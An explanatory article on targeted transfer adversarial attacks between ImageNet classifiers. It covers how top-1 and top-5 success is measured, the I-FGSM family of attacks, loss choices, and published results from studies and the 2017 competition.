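# Transfer of targeted adversarial attacks between ImageNet classifiers, and the reporting of top-1 and top-5 success

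## What is a targeted transfer attack, and what counts as success?

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a machine learning model misclassify it. For a photograph, the alteration is a pattern of small changes to the colour values, often too faint for a person to notice. An image altered to fool one neural network frequently fools others, even those of a different design. Researchers call this transfer. It lets an attacker who cannot inspect a system compute the altered image on a network they do have and then submit it to the system.

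In a targeted transfer attack, the attacker picks a class beforehand, say "teapot", and tries to make a network they have never had access to classify a picture of a dog as that class. This is harder than the goal in most work on transfer, which is only to make the other network misclassify the image. Papers use several measures of success, and the same images can score 0% on one and 50% on another.

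### What an ImageNet classifier returns

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition based on it, which used 1,000 of the collection's categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. An "ImageNet classifier" is normally a network trained on that subset. Each image has exactly one true label, and the organisers chose the classes so that no class contains another. There are therefore 120 classes for dog breeds but no general "dog" class, which makes some wrong answers less impressive than others, because they only mistake one breed for another.

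For each image the network computes 1,000 raw scores, one per class, called logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_{1000}$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example with three classes, in which softmax converts logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2 into probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so softmax keeps the classes in the same order. An ImageNet classifier therefore ranks all 1,000 classes for every image, and its answer is the class at rank 1.

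The competition scored its entrants by top-5 error, the share of images whose true label was missing from the five classes an entrant listed. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. Top-5 scoring was thus already established on ImageNet, and some attack papers have adopted it where top-1 success is too close to zero to distinguish between methods. These papers count a targeted attack as successful if the attacker's chosen class, rather than the true label, is among the model's top five.

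### Surrogate, victim and budget

The attacker computes the altered image on the surrogate, a network whose weights they know, and tests the finished image on the victim network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets out the usual rules, under which the attacker has the surrogate's architecture, parameters and gradients but none of the victim's, and sends the victim no queries while making the image. The ban on queries separates transfer attacks from attacks that submit trial images to the victim and adjust them according to its outputs.

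The word "target" can confuse newcomers because many papers call the victim the "target model", a use unrelated to the target class. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) is one example. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark covering more than a hundred attacks, avoids the confusion by using "victim".

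The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the altered image may differ from the original. It is usually an L-infinity bound, which limits the change to each colour value but not how many values change. Wang and colleagues set it at 16/255. In a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels, this lets the attacker change all 150,528 values by up to 16 each, on a scale from 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, went no higher than 16 in most of their experiments, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

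An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. Kurakin and colleagues objected that on ImageNet, such an attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. They instead targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for the original image, so that a successful attack would cause a larger error, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

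### The basic attack, step by step

Most attacks in this field extend one short loop, the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as the "basic iterative method", and the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives both names for it.

The loop tries to reduce the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target class $t$, $J(x,t) = -\log p_t(x)$, which is zero when the surrogate gives the target a probability of one and grows as that probability shrinks. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient contains one number $g_i$ for each colour value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

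If the attacker changes the values by small amounts $\delta_i$, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. Suppose no $\delta_i$ may be larger than ε in size. Then the sum is lowest when every value moves by the full ε against its own gradient, $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. How large each $g_i$ is makes no difference, only its sign. Taking this step once is the older "fast" method. The linear estimate is good only close to the starting image, however, so I-FGSM takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

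$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{\, x_m - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(x_m, t)\right) \right\}$$

One round of the loop goes like this:

1. Run the current image through the surrogate and compute the loss for the target class.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient for every colour value.
3. Lower each value by α where its gradient is positive, and raise it by α where its gradient is negative.
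4. Clip the result, so that every value stays within ε of the original image and within the range a pixel can have.

For one colour value with original $x$ and proposed new value $x'$, Kurakin and colleagues write the clipping as

$$\min\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

With ε at 16, a pixel value of 100 can end up between 84 and 116. A value of 250 can end up between 234 and 255, because 255 is the maximum.

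An untargeted attack uses the same loop, but with the true class $y$ in place of $t$ and a plus sign in place of the minus sign. The image then moves away from the correct class, but not toward any particular other class.

Step sizes and round counts vary. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 per round, and their rule for the number of rounds gives 20 at a budget of 16. Wang and colleagues use steps of 1.6 and run 10 rounds for untargeted attacks, just enough to reach the budget, but 300 for targeted ones. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, had found that targeted attacks take far longer to reach their best transfer. Over 300 rounds the steps add up to 480, thirty times the budget, so the attack relies heavily on clipping to stay within it.

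Each update aims to lower the loss on the surrogate and doesn't use the victim, so any effect on the victim is a by-product. That effect can be small even for untargeted attacks. When Wang and colleagues ran plain I-FGSM on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a vision transformer, 7.5% of the time. Much of the research since then has changed the attack's loss, its gradient, or the image each round starts from, so that more of the effect transfers to other networks.

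Defenders can use the same loop for adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. The size limit on these attacks, called the training radius, may differ from a later attacker's budget. For example, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 may well face an attack of 16/255.

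### Scoring the result

Take $n$ attacked images. Image $i$ has true class $y_i$, target class $t_i$ and altered version $x_i'$. Let $r(x,c)$ be the rank of class $c$ on the victim, that is, one plus the number of classes with a higher logit. The top-k targeted success rate is the mean of an indicator that equals 1 when the target class makes the victim's first $k$ places and 0 when it does not:

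$$S_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, r(x_i', t_i) \le k \,\right]$$

Setting $k$ to 1 gives top-1 success, and setting it to 5 gives top-5 success. The untargeted error rate looks at the true class instead:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, r(x_i', y_i) > 1 \,\right]$$

$S_k$ never falls as $k$ grows, and at $k = 1000$ it is 100% for any attack. $S_1$ cannot exceed $U$, because the true class is not first when the target class is. $S_5$ can be larger or smaller than $U$.

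"Top-5 success" also changes meaning with the type of attack, as Zhang and colleagues point out. An untargeted attack must push the true class out of the top five, which is harder than pushing it out of first place. A targeted attack only has to get the chosen class into the top five, which is easier than getting it into first place. A targeted attack can be scored as if it were untargeted. Kurakin and colleagues tested their least-likely-class attack, which is targeted, on all 50,000 validation images and plotted how far the network's top-1 and top-5 accuracy fell. By that measure, an image could count as a success without being classified as its target class.

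A paper can also report the rank of a class instead of success at a fixed $k$. Zhang and colleagues call this the interest class rank, where the interest class is the target class in a targeted attack and the true class in an untargeted one. For a single image, the rank determines success at every $k$. (Their inequalities count ranks from zero. They require the target's rank to be smaller than $k$, which would make top-1 success impossible if ranks started at one.) An average rank is less informative. Counting from one, two images with the target at rank 200 have the same mean rank as one image at rank 1 and another at rank 399, but top-1 success is 0% for the first pair and 50% for the second.

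### A dog and a teapot

Suppose a photograph shows a golden retriever, and an attacker runs I-FGSM on the surrogate with "teapot" as the target class. The attacker then sends the resulting image to two victim models.

| Network | Rank of "golden retriever" | Rank of "teapot" | Untargeted success | Top-1 targeted success | Top-5 targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 60 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
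| Victim A | 2 | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Victim B | 1 | 200 | no | no | no |

Victim A's top prediction is "Labrador retriever", which is the wrong breed, so the attack counts as an untargeted success, though of the kind that Kurakin and colleagues found uninteresting. The target, "teapot", ranks third, which is a top-5 success but a top-1 failure. Averaged over the two victims, the success rates for this image are 50% untargeted, 0% top-1 and 50% top-5.

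If victim A instead ranked "golden retriever" first, "Labrador retriever" second and "teapot" still third, the untargeted attack would fail, because the victim would classify the photograph correctly. The image would still count as a top-5 targeted success. A top-1 targeted success is never possible when the victim classifies the image correctly.

The attack fails on victim B by all three measures. If "teapot" ranked 700th for the unaltered photograph, the attack raised it by 500 places, but only the rank itself would show this.

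The surrogate's row is not a transfer result, since the attacker built the image on that network. Including it in the average would raise top-1 success in this example from 0% to 33%. Published tables contain such averages. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues averages each attack's results over thirteen networks and defences, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. In its table of targeted results, an attack abbreviated SU averages 10.8%. Without SU's 100% on the surrogate, the other twelve entries average 3.4%.

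The success rate also depends on which images are in the denominator. Gu and colleagues define transfer only for images that already fool the surrogate, so their "fooling rate" is the number of images that fool both networks divided by the number that fool the surrogate. The formula for $S_k$ above divides by all attacked images. If the attack fails on the surrogate for a tenth of the images, and none of those work on the victim, a rate of 9% over all images becomes 10% under Gu and colleagues' definition.

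A success rate also needs a clean baseline, the rate at which the unaltered images already meet the criterion. For a photo of a retriever, the baseline should be close to zero if the target class is teapot, but it could be high, at least for top-5 success, if the target is Labrador. The problem is greater in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026), which generates new images without a pixel budget and, in one variant, places an object of the target class beside the main subject. If a classifier then ranks the target class in its top five, it may simply be classifying that object correctly. Alongside top-5 success on its victim models, the paper reports a rate that excludes every image whose target class was in the top five before the attack.

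## Why does the chosen class rarely carry over to another network?

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first extensive test of targeted transfer on ImageNet. Its attacks could make any one of five networks output a chosen class for every image tried, but the other four networks almost never output that class. It was easy, however, to make those four give some wrong answer.

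### One surrogate at a time

The five networks were ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16, and GoogLeNet. Liu and colleagues drew 100 validation images at random from those that all five classified correctly, because transfer to a network that already gets the image wrong means little. This also means that top-1 success on the unaltered images is zero. For each image, they picked by hand a target class far in meaning from the true one, such as "sea lion" for a pug or "window screen" for a viaduct.

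Their main attack differs from I-FGSM. It runs 100 rounds of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each colour value, to lower the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target class. It has no fixed perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues controlled the size of the change through the optimiser's learning rate and reported it as a root mean square deviation (RMSD) over all $N$ colour values:

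$$d(x',x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

The average RMSD was about 23 on the scale from 0 to 255. Under the now common budget of 16/255, no single value can change by more than 16, so the RMSD cannot exceed 16 either. These images were therefore altered more heavily than those in most later work, and small perturbations cannot explain the poor transfer.

| Surrogate | Targeted, on the surrogate | Targeted, on the other four | Targeted, on the other four, RMSD about 31 | Untargeted, on the other four |
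|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 1–2% | 0–2% | 81–89% |
| ResNet-101 | 100% | 1–3% | 0–5% | 79–88% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 1–4% | 1–3% | 77–82% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 78–95% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0–1% | 0–2% | 61–81% |

All the rates in the table are top-1, and RMSD is about 23 except in the fourth column. Five surrogates with four victims each make 20 pairs, and 100 images per pair make 2,000 trials. The target class came first in 31 of them, while the untargeted attack succeeded in about 80% of its trials. One percentage point is one image for each pair, so the differences between pairs in the targeted columns are too small to interpret. Raising RMSD to about 31 put the target class first in 30 trials instead of 31. Top-5 success was also low, at or below 11% for every pair.

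For comparison, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with an RMSD of 23.6 to the same images. The networks still classified between 67% and 86% of them correctly, and none of the noisy images was classified as its target class. The untargeted transfer therefore depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

They also sent the targeted images made on VGG-16 to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and label set they did not know. By their subjective judgement, Clarifai gave labels irrelevant to the true content for 57% of the images, but labels close to the intended target for only 2%.

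### One inequality or 999

Part of the gap follows from the definitions. In terms of the victim's logits $z_c$, with $y$ the true class and $t$ the target as before, the two kinds of attack succeed when

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{c\neq y} z_c > z_y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad z_t > \max_{c\neq t} z_c$$

An untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 other classes overtakes the true class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if one particular class beats all 999 others. If a perturbation lowers the victim's logit for the true class, "pug", a lot but raises the logit for the target, "sea lion", only a little, some third class will probably rank first.

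The third class is not random. Liu and colleagues found that when two networks both misclassified an untargeted adversarial image made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label between 13% and 40% of the time, depending on the pair. Uniform guessing among the 999 wrong classes would give about 0.1%. They call this the "same mistake effect". In the four pairs that include VGG-16 itself, the two networks gave the same wrong label on 15 to 19 images out of 100.

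With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the same photographs and nearly the same distortion, another network agreed with VGG-16's wrong label for 15 to 19 images when any wrong label would do, but for only one or two when Liu and colleagues had chosen the label beforehand. So networks share some of their errors, but the shared errors tend to be ones the attacker did not choose. Part of the agreement comes from a few catch-all labels, which don't help an attacker who wants a different label, such as "sea lion". For example, "jigsaw puzzle" was the wrong answer for 15% of the images on VGG-16 and for 7% to 12% on the other networks.

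### Gradients at nearly right angles

An attack on a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, so its transfer depends partly on how closely the victim's gradient points in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Liu and colleagues found that the cosine, averaged over the images, was between 0.01 and 0.04 for every pair of networks, with the highest value for two ResNets.

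These values are close to zero, though not quite what pure chance would give. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 colour values typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size, positive or negative. The networks' gradients therefore agree slightly more than random directions would. Even so, the agreement is weak. If the attacker moves the image a short distance $r$ along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss changes by roughly

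$$r\,\lVert g_{\text{victim}}\rVert\cos\theta$$

At a cosine of 0.02, this is one-fiftieth of what the same distance along the victim's own gradient would achieve.

Untargeted attacks do transfer well, although this alone would suggest that they shouldn't. To help explain this, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, calculate how many mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with a given gradient. For perpendicular directions, the squared cosines with any fixed vector add up to at most one, so $k$ of them must satisfy $k\alpha^2 \le 1$. The maximum is therefore $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, as long as the space has that many dimensions. This allows 25 directions when $\alpha = 0.2$ and 2,500 when $\alpha = 0.02$. Two perpendicular directions can therefore both raise the same network's loss.

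They then looked for such directions on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digit images. For one fully connected network, they found an average of about 44 perpendicular perturbations per image that caused an error, and about 25 of these also misled a second, deeper network. For two convolutional networks, the averages were about 15 and 2. They also measured how far an image must move to leave its correct class. For the neural network, the distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 on average, while the gap between its boundary and the other model's was 0.32. Their perturbations had a length of 5, and an attack that goes that far past the surrogate's boundary usually crosses the victim's boundary too.

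Gradient alignment still matters. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a direct test on eight pairs of small MNIST networks trained to have parallel gradients and eight pairs trained to have perpendicular ones. Median transfer rates were about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

However, none of this distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks. The counting argument also applies to the gradient of the target-class loss, since many perpendicular directions lower that loss a little, and Tramèr and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. Why the chosen class in particular fails to carry over depends on what lies on the far side of the boundary.

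### A plane through one photograph

Liu and colleagues drew a map of it. They took one photograph, of an anemone fish, and two perpendicular directions of unit length: $\delta_1$, the gradient direction of VGG-16, and $\delta_2$, chosen at random. Every point $(u,v)$ of the plane stands for an altered image

$$x + u\,\delta_1 + v\,\delta_2$$

and they recorded each network's label for each point.

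For each of the five networks, a closed curve around the original photograph encloses the points that the network still classifies as "anemone fish". The five curves lie close together, and all five are narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A step along that gradient long enough to leave the correct region on one network therefore tends to leave it on the others.

The step has to be long enough for the error to transfer. When Liu and colleagues ran their untargeted attack with a much smaller learning rate, the RMSD fell to between 1.2 and 1.6. The images still fooled the surrogate every time, but fooled the other networks at most 16% of the time. On the map, VGG-16 has a small hole inside its "anemone fish" region that the other networks lack, and only VGG-16 misclassifies an image that lands in such a hole. Larger distortions move the image past these holes, to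 where the other networks misclassify it too.

Outside the curves, the models' labels soon differ. Just beyond the boundary along the gradient, all three ResNets assign the label "orange", which is another example of the same mistake effect. Further out, even the ResNets' labels differ. This doesn't affect an untargeted attack, which succeeds anywhere outside the curve, but a targeted attack can fail because the victim may assign a different label where the surrogate assigns "sea lion".

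Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, note that the gap between targeted and untargeted rates seems to contradict the idea that networks have similar boundaries, which should produce identical answers. The map suggests a possible explanation, which is that the boundary around the true class can be similar across networks while the boundaries between the many wrong classes differ.

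The plane also contains few labels. Liu and colleagues counted nine on ResNet-50, ten each on VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 each on ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. On each network, then, at least 979 of the 1,000 classes appear nowhere in the plane, so no point in it is a successful targeted attack for those classes. They suggest this partly explains why one-step targeted attacks, which move along a single line, fail. At an RMSD of about 23.6, such attacks reached the target class for only 1% of images even on the surrogate.

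Liu and colleagues drew a second map to show the regions for a target class. They computed a targeted image on four networks together, leaving out ResNet-101, and plotted the plane defined by the original photograph, the altered image and a random direction. The target-class regions of the four networks lined up well. ResNet-101's region had almost the same centre but was much smaller. So regions for the same target can overlap between networks, and an attack can find the overlap more easily if it searches on several networks at once. An image computed on a single surrogate only has to lie in that surrogate's region, so it may fall outside the part that other networks share.

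### What the map cannot prove

The cosines are averages over many images, but the maps show two planes through a single photograph. The first plane covers two of some 150,000 dimensions, so a class absent from it may lie a short distance outside it. The iterative attack reached the hand-picked target class on the surrogate for all 100 images, at an RMSD of about 23, so target regions are within reach. The count of 21 labels reflects how few classes a two-dimensional slice contains, and is not evidence that the space around an image contains few classes.

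For the same reason, the label count applies much more to one-step attacks than to iterative ones. An iterative attack recomputes its gradient and leaves the plane. It fails in a different way, because its images reach the target class on the surrogate but not on the victim. The label count applies only loosely even to one-step attacks, since the plane follows VGG-16's gradient for an untargeted attack, whereas a targeted attack would move in another direction, toward its target class.

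A single photograph may also be unrepresentative. Katzir and Elovici trained 101 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They used one as the surrogate and the other 100 as victims, and made 100 altered versions of each source image. On MNIST, the share of victims that an altered image fooled varied far more between source images than between versions of the same one. The standard deviation was 0.18 over all the altered images, but 0.02 on average within a source image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 0.45 and 0.19. Some images transfer easily, but most hardly transfer at all. These are small datasets, and the attack is designed to stop right at the surrogate's boundary, so the rates are weak evidence about ImageNet. But if transfer depends this much on the source image, a map of the surroundings of one anemone fish photograph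 can illustrate an explanation but can't establish it.

Liu and colleagues found that the curves on the map are a simplification. When they moved another photograph along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's prediction changed from right to wrong and back more than once before it stayed wrong. The boundaries therefore align only in their rough position.

### The 2017 competition

A contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference provided independent evidence soon afterwards. Teams submitted programs that altered images or classified them, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence, with perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) collects the results and the leading teams' own accounts.

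Three of the best-placed teams in the targeted track wrote that the target class did not carry over:

- FatFingers, in third place, ran the most systematic check. They built ten-round iterative attacks on single networks and tested them on many others with 1,000 images. The attacks generally worked on the network they were built on. On other networks they lowered the accuracy, but the rate of hits on the target class was close to zero.
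- TsAIL, the winners, observed no targeted transfer at all. They attacked a group of commonly used networks directly instead, presumably in the hope that the defenders would be using the same ones.
- Sangxia Huang, in second place, concluded that his targeted attack "does not transfer well and is not robust". Small random rotations and rescalings during the attack, which he used in his untargeted entry, severely reduced targeted success even on the networks under attack. The images usually got a wrong label, just not the intended one.

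The final scores fit these explanations. The best untargeted attack fooled the defences 78% of the time, while the best targeted attack hit its chosen class 40% of the time. The defences probably included networks that the attackers already had, so the 40% is not a transfer rate. Each targeted attack scored no hits against at least one defence.

The teams' remarks are brief, and two of the three come without a table of single-network results. FatFingers also ran only ten rounds, very few by the standard Zhao and colleagues later set, so some of the near-zero rates are due to how early attacks worked as well as to differences between networks. Later methods raised the rates greatly. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest attack from a single ResNet-50 reached the target class on VGG-16 for 80.5% of images, within a perturbation budget of 16/255.

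## Which attack methods raise targeted transfer from a single surrogate?

Targeted attacks made with plain I-FGSM almost never transfer to another network. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) ran I-FGSM for 400 iterations on ResNet-50. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, classified 4.5% of the resulting images as the target class. A combination of newer techniques raised this to 93.6% with the same surrogate, images and budget.

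Most of the figures in this area come from five studies with nearly identical set-ups. They use the 1,000 images from the 2017 competition, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a step size of 2/255, and they measure top-1 success. The attacks below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless another is named.

### Momentum, smoothing and random resizing

Most recent targeted attacks build on three changes to I-FGSM that were originally meant to improve untargeted transfer. Zhao and colleagues examined how each affects targeted attacks.

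Momentum, abbreviated MI, replaces the latest gradient with a running sum $g$ of the gradients so far:

$$g_{m+1} = \mu\, g_m + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_m,t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_m,t)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_m - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{m+1})\right\}$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every round's contribution the same total size. The decay factor μ sets how fast old gradients fade. With μ = 0, the rule reduces to I-FGSM. Qin and colleagues use μ = 1 in their experiments, so old gradients never fade. Accumulating gradients favors directions that persist over many rounds, because those that flip back and forth cancel out.

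Gradient smoothing, abbreviated TI for "translation-invariant", aims at a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Averaging the gradients of many shifted copies would be slow. The attack instead computes one gradient and convolves it with a small kernel $W$, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_m - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(W * \nabla_x J(x_m,t)\right)\right\}$$

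Random resizing and padding, abbreviated DI for "diverse input", changes the image that the surrogate sees. With a set probability (0.7 in the experiments by Qin and colleagues), the attack resizes the image by a random amount and pads it. Otherwise it leaves the image alone. If $R_m$ is the random change in round $m$, the rule is

$$x_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_m - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(R_m(x_m),t)\right)\right\}$$

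The attacker computes the loss on the resized copy, then backpropagates through the resizing to get the gradient for the pixels of the unresized image. The attacker updates and submits the unresized image.

The three changes fit together in one rule, which Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, write as

$$g_{m+1} = \mu\, g_m + \frac{W * \nabla_x J(R_m(x_m),t)}{\lVert W * \nabla_x J(R_m(x_m),t)\rVert_1}$$

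with the same sign step and clipping as before. Papers abbreviate the combination as MI-TI-DI, TMDI, DTMI or MTDI.

### Why random resizing matters most

Qin and colleagues recorded targeted success on DenseNet-121 after different numbers of rounds. All the attacks in the table use the logit loss, which maximises the target class's logit.

| Attack | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 400 rounds |
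|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| with MI | 3.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| with TI | 2.5% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| with DI | 8.4% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| with MI, TI and DI | 16.3% | 66.9% | 71.4% | 74.9% |
| with Admix | 23.6% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 54.6% |

Extra iterations help little unless the attack varies the input. Plain I-FGSM gains about four percentage points between 10 and 100 iterations and nothing after that, and adding momentum or smoothing makes little difference. With random resizing, success rises from 8.4% to 62.6%. Admix, which blends in parts of images from other classes, does about as well, although it stops improving after 100 iterations.

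Random resizing helps untargeted attacks too, but less. In the same study, plain I-FGSM with 400 rounds already fooled DenseNet-121 on 79.2% of images, and resizing raised that to 99.0%, a gain of 20 points compared with 58 for targeted attacks.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that resizing works because it varies from round to round. Surrogate gradients that depend on the image's exact size and position don't persist across rounds, so a more general pattern for the target class builds up. TI uses the same kernel in every round, so it adds less variety. MI steadies the search but doesn't make its direction more accurate for a particular class.

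To look for such general patterns, Wei and colleagues used DenseNet-121 to make two perturbations for each image, one with I-FGSM and one with MI-TI-DI. They then added each perturbation to all the other images and counted how many of the resulting images DenseNet-121 assigned to the target class. Each MI-TI-DI perturbation worked on more images than its I-FGSM counterpart. They concluded that perturbations that work on many images also tend to transfer between networks.

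However, the comparison involves only two attacks, which differ in three ways. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues also complicates the conclusion, because it shows that a perturbation can work across many images without working across networks. Starting from a plain grey image, they computed one perturbation per target class and added it to all 1,000 photographs. This produced the target class for 65.9% of photographs on VGG-16 but only 22.8% on ResNet-50, apparently with each network serving as its own surrogate. Yet VGG-16 is by far the worse surrogate. Their best attack transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 for 62.7% of images, but from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 for only 11.2%.

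### Why cross-entropy stalls

The choice of loss makes the next largest difference. In terms of the surrogate's logits, the cross-entropy loss for the target class is

$$J = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the target's logit, and to the logit of any other class $i$, gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i$$

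With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the target logit $z_t$ has magnitude 0.5 when the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. The attack therefore slows down once the surrogate gives the target a high probability, although the victim may still give it a low one. Zhao and colleagues propose the logit loss, $-z_t$, whose derivative with respect to $z_t$ is −1 at any probability.

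Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the margin between the target's logit and the highest non-target logits for 50 attacked images on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin grew quickly and then levelled off, after which the top logits fell by similar amounts. Under the logit loss, the margin kept growing. With a large margin on the surrogate, the target can still rank first on a victim model whose logits differ.

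A shrinking gradient cannot be the whole explanation, though. I-FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and MI as defined above divides each gradient by its size, so a gradient a hundred times smaller produces the same step. Size matters only when an implementation omits that division, as the algorithm printed in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues) does. The large early gradients can then outweigh the small later ones in the running sum.

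The two losses also differ in direction. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p_t)\left(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i\neq t}\frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x z_i\right)$$

Taking the sign of the gradient removes the factor $1-p_t$. The remaining direction raises the target's logit and lowers a weighted average of the other classes' logits, with the most weight on the classes that the surrogate ranks highest. The victim may rank different classes highest. The logit loss does not include this weighted average.

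A result from Zhao and colleagues supports this second explanation. They also tested the older Carlini and Wagner (C&W) loss, which uses logits too but pushes down other classes as well. From ResNet-50, it did 20% worse on average than the logit loss. But Zeng and colleagues tested an attack called SH that suppresses other high-scoring classes, and it did slightly better than the logit loss. So suppressing other classes doesn't in itself hurt transfer, and how an attack does it seems to matter.

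Weng and colleagues' remedy is to keep cross-entropy but divide all the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Raising $T$ keeps $p_t$ away from one for longer and spreads the weight over more of the other classes. After 300 rounds, success on DenseNet-121 was 19.5% at $T = 0.5$, 42.7% at the usual $T = 1$, 77.8% at $T = 5$ and 72.3% at $T = 100$. The logit loss reached 71.8%, close to the result at $T = 100$, because at very high temperatures all the other classes get equal weight, their contributions nearly cancel, and the gradient points in the same direction as the logit loss's. Because temperature changes both the size and the direction of the gradient, the experiment doesn't show which of the two causes the stall.

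### Po+Trip

An earlier attempt to fix cross-entropy, the Po+Trip loss of 2020, has two parts. The "Po" part is a Poincaré distance, a measure of distance inside a ball that grows without limit toward the edge. It compares the surrogate's normalised logit vector $u$ with a vector $v$ that has nearly 1 for the target class and 0 for all others:

$$d(u,v)=\operatorname{arccosh}\left(1+\frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

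The "Trip" part is a triplet loss, which pulls the logit vector toward the target class and pushes it away from the true class until it is closer to the first than to the second by a set margin.

The Poincaré distance is meant to correct the shrinking gradient, but it may overcorrect. At a point a fraction $s$ of the way from the centre of the ball to its edge, in the target's direction, a small movement outward reduces the distance to the target at a rate of $2/(1-s^2)$. This rate is about 2.7 at $s = 0.5$, 10.5 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The gradient is therefore largest near the target, where a large step can overshoot. This is less of a problem for sign-based attacks, because they ignore the gradient's overall size.

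Weng and colleagues found that the margin levels off under Po+Trip too, only slightly later than under cross-entropy. The normalisation may explain this. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger but leaves both parts of the loss unchanged, so once the logits are in the right proportions, scaling them up to enlarge the margin does not reduce the loss.

### Twenty rounds were too few

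Until 2020, studies of targeted transfer typically stopped their attacks after 20 rounds or fewer, as was customary for untargeted ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the attacks had not converged by then. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison with MI-TI-DI and averaged five runs:

| Loss | DenseNet-121: 20 / 100 / 300 rounds | VGG-16: 20 / 100 / 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0 / 40.2 / 42.7% | 17.4 / 27.6 / 29.1% |
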